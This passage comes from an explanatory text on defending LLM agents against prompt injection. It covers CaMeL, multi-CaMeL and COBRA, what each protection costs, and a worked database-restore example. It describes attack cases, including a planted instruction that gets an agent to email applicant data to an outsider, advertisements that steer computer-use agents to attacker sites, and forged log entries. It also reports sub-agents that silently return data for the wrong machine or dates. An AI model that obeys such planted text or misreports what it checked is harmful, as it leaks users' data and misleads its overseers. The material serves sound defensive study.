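A threshold is useful only if the orchestrator can still judge the evidence. A prompt injection may take over that judgement, so some systems set an agent's permissions before it reads anything untrusted.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL works this way. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. A "privileged" model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.

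An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, then runs the program. To extract the address, it gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the required format, here an email address. The privileged model never receives the email, so an instruction hidden there can't add a step to the program.

The hidden text could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, a weakness of the two-model design Willison had proposed in 2023. To address this, CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and copies those labels to anything derived from the value. Before every action, it checks the labels against a set of rules. A rule might let it email trusted recipients but require it to ask the user about anyone else.

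For the failing server, the program might extract the time of the first error from the log and run an integrity check. If the check finds damage, the program would ask a technician to approve a restore. A sentence planted in the log could change the time the program records, but it could not trigger a restore.

### What this protection costs

CaMeL's developers found that it completed only modestly fewer tasks in the AgentDojo tests described earlier, but other teams later measured a larger loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's rules roughly halved the share of 16 banking tasks it completed, to 37.5%. The paper's own system, Randori, completed about twice that share and resisted all but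 2 of 1,296 attacks.

Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, and the SecureClaw test used an adapted version of CaMeL. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how well CaMeL would do in a system built around it. Still, in all three sets of tests, systems completed fewer tasks with the protection.

### Keeping data out of other agents' instructions

Protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't fully protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of a company's job applicants. One sub-agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. Another sub-agent sent the messages.

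All three agents were using CaMeL. It treated the planted text as data in the orchestrator and the database agent, so the text didn't change their plans. But the orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent added a step to its plan and emailed the data to the outsider.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. One holds the instruction, which can't contain anything that came from a tool. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's planner can use in its program but can't read. The table shows the results for five models. The attacks and the ordinary tasks come from different benchmarks, and the last two columns show how many percentage points lower the agents' task completion rate was than without CaMeL.

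| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Loss, all five models | Loss, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 22 points | 13 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have worked. For a current model, CaMeL may therefore add little protection against these attacks, but it still leaves noticeably more tasks unfinished. Most of these failures occurred because the agents committed to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when they needed one.

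### False data inside a permitted plan

A fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false facts. If the plan is "restore the database if the log shows errors before 2:10", a forged error timed at 1:30 will trigger the restore, even though the log entry contains no instruction.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for the situations it expects, such as a cookie notice. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice and sent the agent to the attacker's website. The paper calls this kind of attack "branch steering". Even without an attack, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models.

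In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on 101 tasks, ranging from bank transfers to changes in medical doses. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against one with a fixed plan. Their own system, COBRA, also limits each branch in advance, including which sites it may contact and which values it may send. No attack succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's performance on ordinary tasks.

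The loss was larger on a separate set of 361 computer tasks. With the model Sonnet-5, an ordinary agent completed 51.0% of them and COBRA completed 38.8%.

COBRA's limits also can't establish whether a permitted value is true. Zingrillo and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to read a price from the screen, where an advertisement may display a false one. In 13 of 1,223 tests with malicious tools, COBRA could not tell the harmful request from the legitimate one because the two were identical and the server secretly did something else with the request.

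The false data may also come from a sub-agent that nobody has attacked. In several runs by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates in its instructions and returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator had already fixed its plan, so it could carry on without noticing. A database sub-agent could similarly check last month's rehearsal database instead of the live one. Its report should name the database it checked, and the harness should compare that name with the one in the request.

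### Permissions, staged changes and approval

If false data may get through, the system has to limit the damage that data can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers who recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. For example, a sub-agent that only diagnoses faults needs permission to read the database, but not to change it.

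Permissions often have to be narrower than one might first expect. In one set of tests by Zingrillo and colleagues, COBRA restricted which websites an agent could contact, but not what the agent did there. All 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. In one, the user had asked for a comment on a software project, and the injected text instructed the agent to add a key giving access to the project's code. When COBRA also had a list of each site's operations, it blocked all 14 attacks.

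Dividing a change into stages gives the orchestrator time to find a mistake before it becomes permanent. In the TrustFork runs, corrections were much less effective after the first action than before it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Such a rule could require the harness to save a copy of the live database before anything overwrites it.

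A person can give the final approval for a step that nobody can undo, but only if they still have the time and attention to judge it. Nguyen and colleagues describe how a workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five approval requests, and the reviewer ends up clicking "Approve All". An attacker can also exploit a system that goes ahead when nobody answers. If it waits only two hours, a request sent on Friday evening will take effect before anyone reads it on Monday. The system should therefore treat an unanswered request as refused. Willison points out that even careful people make mistakes when they are tired, and cites a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. It makes sense to save approval requests for the few steps that could do lasting harm.

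### The server example from report to restore

The database sub-agent reports that records are damaged and recommends a restore. The provenance record shows that the sub-agent relied on a single log on the failed server and didn't open the live files. The orchestrator had also planned to cancel a network test because of this report, but it lets the test continue because the report may be false.

The probability that a restore is needed is 31%, well above the 17% required for the reversible step. The harness blocks changes to the live database, saves a snapshot of it on another machine and loads the last backup onto a spare machine. If the report is false, the shop has lost some time and disk space. A forged log alone could trigger these steps but not the overwrite, because the sub-agent has no permission to change the live data.

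The orchestrator now needs one observation that doesn't depend on the log. The harness runs an integrity check on the snapshot and sends the output straight to the orchestrator. It uses a clean copy of the checking program, because an intruder who altered the log may have altered the server's copy too. A verifier agent could help interpret the output.

If the check reports damage, the error rates used earlier raise the probability of damage to 98%, above the 90% needed for the full restore. But the restore will help only if the backup is sound, so the harness runs the same check on the copy it loaded onto the spare machine.

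The orchestrator wrote down the conditions for the full restore before it saw either result. The check must find damage in the live data and none in the backup, the snapshot must be readable, and a technician must approve. The approval screen shows that the restore will replace the live order database, when the backup was made, and how many later orders will disappear. If the technician doesn't answer, the live database stays frozen and the harness alerts someone else.

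The snapshot also makes a mistaken restore less harmful, because staff could use it to recover the missing orders. If this reduces the loss from 90 to 30, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%. The orchestrator should use the lower threshold only after confirming that the snapshot opens.

If the check finds no damage, the probability falls to about 2%. The orchestrator then cancels the restore, lets changes to the database resume, and investigates the software change and the network. It also compares the log with a protected copy to find the source of the errors. An integrity check can miss a false price in an otherwise intact record, so a customer's complaint about a wrong price would be a reason to re-examine the database. If the check crashes, the probability stays at 31% and the full restore has to wait.
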